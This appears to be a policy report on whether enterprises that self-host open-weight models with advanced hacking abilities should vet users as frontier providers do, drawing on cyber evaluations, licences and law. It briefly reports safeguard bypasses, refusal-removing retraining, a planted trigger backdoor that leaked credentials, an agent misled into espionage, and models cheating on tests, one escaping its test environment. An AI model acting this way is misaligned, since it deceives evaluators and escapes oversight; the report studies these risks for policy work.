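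A company that modifies a model can become a provider itself. The guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a bank would become the provider of a modified version only if its own changes used more than 10²⁵, and even then its duties would cover only the modification. Ordinary fine-tuning on a bank's code takes a minute fraction of that, as does the brief retraining that removes a model's refusals. A test based on computing power makes sense for identifying companies that build substantially new models, but it is a poor way to identify those that make an existing model more dangerous.

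An enterprise can also become a provider without retraining a model. Some developers' licences exclude the European Union. Under the Commission's interpretation, a company that still builds such a model into a product for the European market takes on the provider's duties for that model. This would apply to some security vendors, but not to a bank that doesn't build the model into a product.

Most enterprises will be deployers under the Act, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties would be useful for a company running a model capable of hacking, but they apply only to high-risk systems and are not yet in force. Levi and colleagues give recruitment and credit scoring as examples of high-risk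 uses. Scanning one's own software for flaws is not on the list of high-risk uses. A bank could one day have to keep logs and assign human oversight when it uses an open-weight model to score loan applicants, but not when it uses the same model to look for ways into its own network.

### Older law that reaches the enterprise

Computer-misuse law applies to anybody who breaks into a system, with or without AI. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030, which punishes intentional access without authorisation and the knowing transmission of code that intentionally causes damage. Section 4 of the June executive order directs the attorney general to give priority to this statute, and to the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud, when people use AI, including AI agents, for illegal access. Levi and colleagues advise companies to check that neither insiders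 nor outsiders can use the companies' own AI systems for such access.

This law does less about careless supply. To convict an enterprise of aiding a customer's attack, a prosecutor must generally show that it knew of the crime and meant to help, and an enterprise that never asks its customers what they are doing will seldom know. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but failing to run checks does not usually count as deliberate ignorance. The statute also lets victims sue, but section 1030(g) bars claims for the negligent design of software. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is somewhat stricter. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply a program or data while believing that it is likely to be used in a computer crime. That gives a British firm a reason to take warning signs about a customer seriously, though it imposes no duty to look for them.

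A company can be liable for negligence even if it intended no harm. A victim would have to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to act reasonably and caused the loss as a result. Suppose a security firm gives an unknown customer an unfiltered model, and the customer uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital could argue that this was a foreseeable result of supplying such a tool without checks, and could cite the vetting at OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence of what careful companies do. But the claim would face serious obstacles, because courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime, and many restrict claims for purely financial loss. The hospital would also have to find out which model the attacker used and who supplied it.

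Banks face additional rules. Federal information-security standards require American banks to control access to their systems and watch for attacks. New York's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, requires the financial companies it covers to limit access privileges and monitor what authorised users do. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to manage technology risks and report major incidents. A supervisor could reasonably ask under any of these rules how a bank controls a model that can break into networks. But the rules mainly protect the bank and its customers. For example, US federal regulators require a bank to notify them within 36 hours of a serious computer-security incident, meaning one that disrupts, or is likely to disrupt, the bank's own operations. If an employee used the bank's model to attack someone unconnected to the bank,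 the bank might not have to report it under this rule.

### The accountability gap

For the bank's security team, the two routes to a model compare as follows.

| Party | Hosted access to a restricted model | Self-hosting downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | State transparency laws; in the EU, a duty to mitigate systemic risk; possible export directives | The same state and EU duties, but almost no control over copies after release |
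| Distributor | None involved | No vetting duty; may apply checks the developer has chosen |
| Compute host | Runs the model under its agreement with the developer | Its rental contract with the bank, if the bank rents machines |
| Bank | Contract with the provider: truthful application, approved purposes, no sharing without consent, reports of suspected misuse, indemnity, monitoring, and an end to use if the provider withdraws access. Also computer-misuse law, negligence and banking rules | The model's licence. Also computer-misuse law, negligence and banking rules |
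| Bank's employees | Computer-misuse law and the bank's own policies | The same |
| Onward users | Ordinarily none, because the contract forbids sharing | Computer-misuse law and whatever terms the bank sets |

The accountability gap is the difference between the two cells in the bank's row. It consists of the duties to an outside party that an organisation accepts in order to use a restricted cyber capability on a provider's servers, but that nobody imposes when it runs a comparable capability from downloaded weights. A self-hosting bank may hold itself to similar rules, but no outsider has the right to know whether it does or the power to stop it from using the capability.

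Nearly all of the difference between the bank's obligations when it uses a frontier provider's model and when it downloads an open-weight one comes from contract. Public law treats the bank much the same in both cases, and it can hold the bank responsible after an attack whichever model the bank used. A statute requiring enterprises to vet the users of downloaded models would therefore go further than American law now goes for frontier providers, which vet users by choice. In Europe the difference is smaller, because providers already have a duty to mitigate risks, and vetting can help them meet it.

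The gap is also wider for some companies than for others. A bank's supervisors can inspect its controls, and the bank could lose its licence if it ignored its supervisors. A new company that uses the same downloaded model to sell automated penetration tests may have no supervisor.

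## Which open-weight models have advanced cyber capabilities

If the duty to check users applied to every downloaded model, it would cover a retailer that uses a small one to sort customer emails. Frontier providers don't vet users for that kind of work, so a rule modelled on theirs needs to set a level of hacking ability above which a model counts as advanced. That would naturally be the level at which providers start to restrict access, but it changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, notes that a capability considered advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

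Hacking also involves several abilities, and a model may be good at finding flaws in code but worse at writing exploits for them or carrying an attack through a whole network. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. Whether GLM-5.3 ranked above these closed models under a law would therefore depend on which test the law used.

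### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most careful public measurement. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that by mid-2026 the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

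AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It first gave them 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a data analyst with little security training to those for someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. AISI then compared the models' release dates with those of closed models that had similar results. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

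The second part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. The best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier.

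AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. When a model stalls partway through, the testers also can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The 2025 figures come from internal work, so the narrowing of the lag is harder to check than its current size.

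How large a gap in ability a lag in months represents also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI's estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the faster rate, a model four months behind the leader has a little over half its capability on this scale, and a model seven months behind has about a third. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI matched GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro to closed models from before that jump, and warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

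Open-weight models' lower prices partly offset their lag. At advertised prices, a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A user could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts help when a model succeeds occasionally, but not when it is incapable of a required step.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

A joint test a month later compared an open-weight model with closed models from after the jump. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due for release. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

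| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones: completed attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it gives partial credit for 16 capabilities, from reaching the vulnerable code up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall without ever achieving arbitrary code execution. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, and the leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's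 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The zero offers limited reassurance because browser engines are among the most carefully defended software in the world, and a criminal who wants to get into a small company can usually find an easier way in. The two institutes concluded from the range that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has initial access.

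It succeeded once in ten attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate is 10 per cent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But The Last Ones has no defenders, imposes no penalty for setting off alarms and contains an attack route that its designers planted. On a real network, early failures might alert defenders.

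The institutes call the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone. The institutes also tested the American models with the outer safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks. For somebody without vetted access, the practical difference between Kimi K3 and the closed models was therefore smaller than it appears in the table.

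### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The gap in writing exploits narrowed within weeks. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and at first offered it only to selected security partners, much as frontier providers do. It announced the model on 14 August and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives its ExploitBench score as 54.4 per cent, more than double its predecessor's. The figure is Z.ai's own, but it is 2.2 times what the British and American institutes measured for GLM-5.2, which is consistent with the claimed doubling. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

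*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April. It finds that both are strong at building complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of the paper's simulated tests. If these findings are right, the jump in capabilities seen in April reached downloadable models in four to five months, which is within the lag AISI measured for earlier models.

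Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own restrictions were wise. CAISI, whose assessment they quote, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. This supports its rank among open-weight models but does not establish that it equals Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 still looks weaker on whole attacks. In tests by the security research firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

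Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the version for release solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent.

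All four percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 21. If the test had only 21 tasks, the filtered model solved two fewer than the unfiltered one, a difference too small to show that the filtering had much effect. The rise from Kimi K3 is much larger, and even the filtered model would be a strong candidate for any list of advanced models.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of closed models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range to date, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. Both of OpenAI's Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the safeguards,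 nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI has not yet reported Zero Energy results for other developers' models, so the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the best open-weight model is unknown.

### Three ways to set a threshold

A legislator could set a fixed score, such as 50 per cent on ExploitBench, and count any model that reaches it as advanced. Companies could look up whether their model was on the list of those that qualify, and the list would not change when a provider changed its policy. But AISI estimates that capability doubles every 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year, so ordinary models would soon reach a score that was impressive when it was chosen.

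Scores can also mislead. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 broke instructions in some of its tests, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Constantin also reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Such cheating can lift a model above a threshold it would otherwise miss. Conversely, a developer that wants to stay off the list could train a model to do badly on the one test used for listing.

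A parity test would fit the reason for the duty more closely. It would cover an open-weight model once that model matched one that providers restrict. The comparison would require the same tests for both models and a margin for error. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent. A difference that small could easily reverse on another set of tasks. A parity test would also let companies influence the scope of the law. A provider could bring a rival's open-weight model under the duty by restricting a weak model of its own, or remove it by lifting a restriction.

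The law would have to specify which restricted model sets the standard. If the standard is always the strongest restricted model, it rises with each release, and open-weight models that stay four to seven months behind never reach it. If the standard is a named model from a particular date, the rule works much like a fixed score.

Californian and European law already use training compute, which has the advantage that a developer knows the figure before anyone tests the model. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training data. A hypothetical model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just above the European threshold and about an eighth of the Californian one. The estimate doesn't account for what the training data contains,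 including how much of it concerns security.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on large amounts of text. The extra post-training raised the model's score on the in-house test from 33.3 to 81 per cent. A compute threshold could miss that rise, just as the European test for modified models misses the brief retraining that removes refusals. Compute is more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding which companies owe a duty.

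### When a duty would begin

If a law in force since the start of 2026 had covered every open-weight model scoring at least 50 per cent on ExploitBench, it would not have applied to GLM-5.2 in June (24 per cent) or Kimi K3 in July (32 per cent). GLM-5.3 would have met the threshold with 54.4 per cent, a figure reported by its developer, Z.ai. If the law accepted that figure, its duties would have begun when Z.ai released the weights, about 28 August.

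A cautious legislator would want an independent result. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so if it had confirmed the score, the duty would have started about three weeks after people could first download the model. Some companies would already have been running it by then, and a check at the point of download would miss them, so the duty would have to apply to anyone who runs a listed model.

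Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek released or scheduled five notable open-weight models between June and early November 2026, or about one a month. If that pace continues and between half and all of the new models qualify, the law would cover roughly 7 to 13 models by September 2027, including GLM-5.3. No model would leave the list, and the estimate excludes modified copies and other developers' models.

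The other thresholds give very different dates:

| Threshold | First open-weight model covered | When the duty would begin | Models covered a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Late August or mid-September 2026 | About 7 to 13 |
| Parity with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model in OpenAI's trusted-access programme | GLM-5.2, on AISI's short tasks | June 2026 | Probably a dozen or so |
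| Parity with Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3, on Anthropic's comparison | Late August or late September 2026 | Similar to the ExploitBench rule |
| Parity with the strongest restricted model at any time | None so far | Only if open-weight models catch up | Probably none |
| Training compute | Depends on figures that developers often keep private | On release | Depends on the same figures |

With a lower ExploitBench threshold of 30 per cent, the duty would have started earlier, when Kimi K3 was released in late July. At 75 per cent, close to the average of the leading American models that month, none of these three models would qualify. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether the duty should already be in force or is still some way off.

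A named reference model seems the most workable choice. Mythos Preview would be a reasonable reference because Anthropic thought it too dangerous to release to the public. A public body could list the open-weight models that match it, using several tests rather than one, and review the reference every year. The list would still grow quickly, and the body would eventually have to remove models whose abilities had become ordinary.

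### Who would test modified copies

Lists of models are less useful when enterprises modify what they download, and enterprises choose open-weight models partly so they can do that. A bank might retrain one on its own code, a security vendor might train one on years of penetration-test reports, and either might compress the model to run on cheaper machines. Each change can raise or lower the model's hacking ability. The increase in that ability from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro shows how much further training can add, though Moonshot used far more computing power than an ordinary enterprise could.

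AISI and CAISI could not test every modified copy, because they concentrate on models that may lead the field and most modified copies never leave the company that made them. The original developer can test only what it releases, even if a law requires testing. The enterprise that modified the model is in the best position to test it, because it knows what it changed and has the files.

Ten full runs on a range would cost only about $460 in computing, based on AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2. The expertise to build a range and judge the results is much harder to get, so a small company would probably need a standard test kit or an outside laboratory. The company would also have a reason to stop testing after a low score, because a high score would bring new duties. More attempts and better supporting software can raise a score, so the rule would have to specify the number of attempts and the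 software used.

A simpler rule would spare most companies the testing. A modified copy of a listed model would stay listed unless the company showed that the change had substantially reduced its hacking ability, so a bank that retrained GLM-5.3 on its own code would keep the same duties. A company that modified an unlisted model would have to test it only if it had trained the model for offensive security work or sold it for that purpose. This rule would miss models that became better at hacking as a side effect of general programming training, and companies that lied about their purpose. The alternative is to require tests after every change, even to a model that only sorts a company's email.

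## What duties an enterprise could be given

If a public body lists the open-weight models with advanced cyber capabilities, the law could require a company that wants to run one to identify itself and state its purpose before it gets the weights. It could require the company to control which staff and software agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) may use the model for hacking. It could also require the company to vet anyone else it gives access to, or to keep records and report misuse.

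A legislator could adopt any of these duties without the others. If "the same user checks" means that somebody should vet the enterprise, only the identification duty is needed. The other three duties make the enterprise responsible for what other people do with its copy of the model.

### Identification before download

This duty applies when a company obtains a listed model's weights. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). If the model had been listed, a company would have had to give its legal name, name a responsible person and describe its planned work before downloading the files. These are the first three KYC steps (identity, verification and purpose), with the enterprise as the customer. The distributor, the developer or a public register could check these details.

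Hugging Face already has some of the tools for checking users. Developers can make a model "gated", which means people must request access to it. The request form can ask for the applicant's company, country and intended use. By default, Hugging Face approves requests automatically, so anyone who completes the form gets the model at once. Developers can choose to review each request themselves instead, and anyone they reject cannot apply again. They can also screen people on their own website and send the decisions to Hugging Face by script, as Meta did when it first released Llama 2.

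A gate could cover all three KYC steps if the developer approved requests manually and properly checked identities, but by default it only collects unverified names. Organisations on a paid plan can also gate a whole collection of models. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* explains that approval for one model then covers the rest, including models the developer adds later. A company that gave its purpose for using a weak model could therefore obtain a much stronger one without giving any new information.

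The gate also controls only the official copy. Suppose a developer approves an engineer at a bank, who downloads the files and sends them to one of the bank's suppliers. The supplier needs no Hugging Face account, and the developer's list of approved users still includes only the engineer. The developer can revoke the engineer's access, but this only prevents further downloads. Existing copies keep working, including those on rented machines. For example, the cloud company Exoscale asks for an approved user's token (a code that identifies the account) when a customer sets up a gated model, then runs the model from its own stored copy.

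Whether the engineer has broken any rule depends on the licence. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone copy, distribute, sublicense and sell the model. Requiring approval to download a model with such a licence would be nearly pointless, because the first approved user could lawfully republish the files for anyone to download.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is stricter. An employee who accepts it for an employer binds the employer, and anyone who passes the model on must include the agreement. For instance, a compressed copy of the older Llama 2 that a third party posted on Hugging Face has Meta's licence attached. If Meta ends the 3.2 licence because of a breach, the company must delete the model. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* comes closest to a duty over how others use the model, since licensees promise not to use it, "or allow others to use" it,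 to break the law. But the Llama 3.2 licence does not require anyone to tell Meta who received a copy, so Meta may have contracts with companies it doesn't know about.

Newer licences from Chinese developers restrict business models more than misuse. Under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) explains that a start-up earning $19 million entirely from such sales needs no agreement, but that a large cloud provider that has just begun to offer K3 may need one immediately. On misuse, the licence requires only that use comply with the law. A small firm could therefore sell access to anonymous customers without ever having to contact Moonshot. Alibaba has put similar commercial limits on its flagship Qwen3.8-Max, while DeepSeek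 releases V4-Pro under the permissive MIT licence.

An identification duty would therefore have to cover copies from any source, not only the official page. Whoever supplies a copy would have to confirm that the recipient had registered.

### Control over staff and software agents

A company would have to check its users once anyone inside it could use a listed model to find or exploit software flaws. This duty would be hard to carry out because the same weights can be used to summarise a contract or write an exploit, and they contain no separate hacking function that the company could lock.

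The company would have to control the systems around the model instead. It could send every request through one internal gateway that requires a login and blocks advanced security work unless the user has permission. It could also limit which tools the model can operate and which networks it can reach. Each agent would need its own credentials and a named employee responsible for it, or the logs would record only that some program had acted. Software can already inherit a person's access to restricted models. On Hugging Face, for example, automated jobs can read gated repositories that the user has access to (Hugging Face, 2026).

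No KYC step matches this duty, because KYC concerns a bank's customers, not its staff. Closer precedents are a bank's internal controls and OpenAI's rule that only staff with a valid need may have access. An auditor could test compliance by logging in as an ordinary employee and trying to get a working exploit. This test works only if the company shows the auditor the system it really uses, and Ansari lists lying about which model is running among the ways a deployer could defeat outside controls.

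### Vetting onward users

This duty should begin when somebody outside the company can direct the model. The Kimi K3 licence contains a useful test, although Moonshot wrote it for commercial reasons. The test is whether a third party can "exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A client who receives a finished report has no such control, and Anthropic's rules for security firms make a similar distinction.

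The company would do what a bank does in the first four KYC steps, the last of which is monitoring. For security work, it would also need evidence that the customer owns the target system or has the owner's permission to test it. Ansari points out that checks on model use face a practical problem that checks on training do not, because requests are small, numerous and often generated by other programs. A company would therefore have to vet accounts and leave most of the monitoring to software.

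Outsiders could check compliance with this duty more easily than they could check internal controls, because the product is on sale. A regulator could open an account under a false name, see what the account was allowed to do, and then ask the company for a sample of customer files.

### Records and reports

The duty to keep records would apply whenever someone used a listed model for security work, and the duty to report would apply once the company knew of or reasonably suspected misuse. Together they correspond to the last KYC step. A useful log would show which person or agent made each request, which version of the model answered, which system was the target, and what the model did there.

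Members of OpenAI's programme report misuse to OpenAI, which can cut off the culprit's access. A company running downloaded weights has no equivalent provider to report to. The model's developer may be in another country and could not stop the misuse anyway, so the law would have to name a public body to receive reports, perhaps the national cybersecurity agency.

That body would find it hard to tell whether companies were complying, because a company that reports nothing may have no misuse or may not be looking for it. An auditor could stage some misuse and see whether the company noticed. Detailed logs also reduce privacy, which Ansari considers a more serious problem for monitoring individual requests than for monitoring training runs.

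### Six hard cases

A reasonable allocation of the duties, if every company in the table ran a listed model, might look like this:

| Company | Identify itself | Control staff and agents | Vet onward users | Record and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's attack-testing team | Yes | Yes | None to vet | Yes |
| Coding tool built on a Chinese model | Yes | Yes | Only those who want advanced functions | Yes |
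| Hospital summarising notes | Yes | Block security work for everyone | None to vet | Attempts to get round the block |
| Security contractor | Yes | Yes | Clients who direct the model | Yes, separately for each client |
| University laboratory | Through the university | Yes, including students and visitors | Outside collaborators | Yes |
| Foreign subsidiary | Separately from its parent | Yes | Customers outside the group | Yes, to the local authority |

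The bank is the easiest case because it has no onward users and already has most of the internal controls. But an engineer who moves to another firm takes her Hugging Face approval with her, while the bank keeps the files.

The coding tool is a harder case because its customers can ask for an exploit as easily as for a bug fix. The Kimi K3 licence exempts end-user products whose model is embedded in "specific features or harnesses", which may well include a coding tool. A law based on Moonshot's test of control would need to leave out this exemption. Even so, vetting every programmer who buys the tool would be excessive. The seller could follow the frontier providers and vet only the customers who want fewer restrictions on security work. The model's Chinese origin would not change any of these duties, and customers might not know about it, since the K3 licence requires a product to display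 the model's name only if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

If duties depend on a model's capability, a hospital that uses the model only to summarise notes would have the same duties as a security firm. If they depend on actual use, the hospital would have none, although a dishonest employee could use the same model to attack another hospital. A sensible compromise would be for the hospital to register and connect the model only to its records system, with few other duties while that restriction holds. The hospital could also avoid the duties altogether by choosing a model that isn't listed as subject to them, since summarising notes requires no hacking ability.

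A security contractor's duties depend on how it serves its clients. If its own staff run the model and hand over the results, the clients are not users, but the contractor must still confirm that each client has authority over the systems it wants tested. If clients can instruct the model themselves, the contractor must vet them. If the contractor installs a copy on a client's machines, the client becomes an enterprise with its own duties. A single contract could include all three arrangements.

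A university laboratory would probably keep one copy on a shared cluster used by a changing group of students and visitors. The university is the legal entity, but the professor is more likely to know who uses the model. If the laboratory publishes a retrained version, it also becomes a distributor. Badly explained refusals can hurt researchers too. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, the applicant hallowheart gave Harbin Institute of Technology as an affiliation and robotics research as the purpose. The applicant had been refused access to Meta's SAM 3 vision models and had to ask in a public forum whether more information would help.

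A company that downloads a model's weights may send them to a foreign subsidiary, which then has no need to download them itself. Hugging Face can block people in the European Union from a gated model if the developer asks, but it judges location by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A parent company in New York could therefore download the model and send it to its subsidiary in Paris. The Kimi K3 licence adds affiliates' revenue together but does not specify whether an affiliate is a "third party", so it is unclear whether sharing the model within a corporate group counts as internal use. Registering each subsidiary separately would be tedious, but it would give each country's authority a local company to deal with.

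### Where "enterprise", "download" and "use" break down

"Enterprise" normally suggests a company, but it would be better to define it as anyone who runs a listed model for an organisation or for paying customers. A freelance tester with a rented server can run the same model as a company and sell the same service, so a rule that exempted individuals would encourage some firms to work through freelancers.

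The word "download" also misses some ways a company can get a model. Someone can hand it over on a disk, or a rented host can import it directly. Hugging Face also describes packaged programs for Dell customers that use a stored token to fetch the weights when they start, so an administrator who restarts one has arguably downloaded the model without meaning to. The US telecommunications agency NTIA avoided the problem by describing widely available weights as those the public can download from the internet "or through other mechanisms". A duty on enterprises would be clearer if it used "possess or run a copy" instead.

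A register of file hashes, the short codes that software firms use to recognise files, would match only unaltered copies of a model. Fine-tuning changes a file's hash, and so does compression, which usually stores each weight less precisely. Companies have good reason to want a smaller version of a model such as Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

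Names are not much more reliable. The Llama 3.2 licence requires anyone who distributes an AI model improved with Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name, but this helps only when distributors comply. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) observes that a publisher's identity does not reveal everything a model derives from. It suggests that buyers could require a model bill of materials, which lists a model's components and origins, and combine it with technical checks. That would help an honest company find out whether its fine-tuned model descends from a listed one.

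Buyers most need a list of covered models when the model comes inside other software. A bank that buys a scanning appliance may have a listed model's weights in its server room without knowing it. If the appliance accepts only the bank's own network addresses and returns a report, the vendor should owe the duties, because the bank can do little else with the model. If the bank can extract the weights or write its own instructions, it is in much the same position as a company that downloaded the model.

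"Use" can mean running the model at all, running it for security work, or benefiting from its output. User checks should depend on who can direct the model, because a broader definition can cover too much. The Kimi K3 licence, for example, counts use as internal only if no third party receives the model, its capabilities or its outputs. Read literally, a hospital's use would no longer be internal if it gave a patient a printed summary written by the model.

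### What current guidance asks of enterprises

Microsoft and Nvidia's October 2026 guidance is the closest thing to a common standard for companies that run open-weight models. Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, describes it as a shared taxonomy with evaluations and controls. Markovic reports that it divides the risks into cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias, with 30 narrower types.

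Under the guidance, companies should establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves. A company should use a cryptographic signature to confirm that its file matches the published one. If the model has no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk. Testing alone is not enough, because a model can behave normally until it receives a hidden trigger. The security firm ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor of this kind in a small open model. When the firm ran the model through a coding program, the model leaked the project's credentials as soon as the trigger appeared.

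These measures mainly protect the enterprise from the model. They would also help with the duties discussed here, since a company that has confirmed a model's origin can tell whether the model is on the list. The guidance overlaps most with control over staff and agents, because companies following it would work out what they use a model for, what could go wrong, and which controls they need. Markovic's account does not cover registering with an outside body, vetting customers or reporting misuse.

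The law firm Cooley also bases its advice on the company's own exposure. It recommends human review, documentation and technical safeguards because a self-hosting company may have no indemnity for harmful outputs. A company that fears a lawsuit has some reason to protect outsiders, but only from harm that could be traced to it. None of this guidance is binding, and Maor (2026) warns in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations are adopting open-weight models without addressing the risks.

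## The argument from equal treatment

A bank takes on duties to OpenAI when it uses one of OpenAI's restricted models, but owes almost nothing to any outsider when it runs a downloaded model of similar ability. The main argument for extending user checks is that the risk is the same in both cases, so the duties should be too. It has four premises:

1. Some cyber capabilities are risky enough that whoever grants access to them should know who is using them.
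2. The risk depends on the capability and the user, not on whose machine runs the model.
3. An enterprise that hosts its own copy holds the controls that a provider would have held.
4. Duties should follow control.

If all four are true, an enterprise that runs a model with advanced cyber capabilities has a duty, comparable to a provider's, to vet the people who use its copy. A duty to vet the enterprise itself before it downloads the model would need a separate argument, because the distributor or the developer grants that access.

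Mark MacCarthy, writing for Tech Policy Press, makes a simpler argument of this kind about developers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is a closed model, and Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense for Meta to test 1.2 less rigorously because of a business decision about its release. The comparison is easy to accept because Meta trains and can test both models. A bank and a frontier provider have less in common, so anyone making the argument about enterprises has to show that the bank's position is similar enough to the provider's.

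### Whether risky capabilities call for vetting

The best reason to accept premise 1 is that attackers' requests can look just like defenders' requests. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group presented its requests to Anthropic's coding agent as defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Knowing who was behind the requests might have helped, though a state can set up a respectable-looking company to pass a user check.

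Honest users cause the same difficulty because they may also need to exploit bugs. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explains in Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) that exploiting a bug can be a key step in confirming that it is real and worth fixing.

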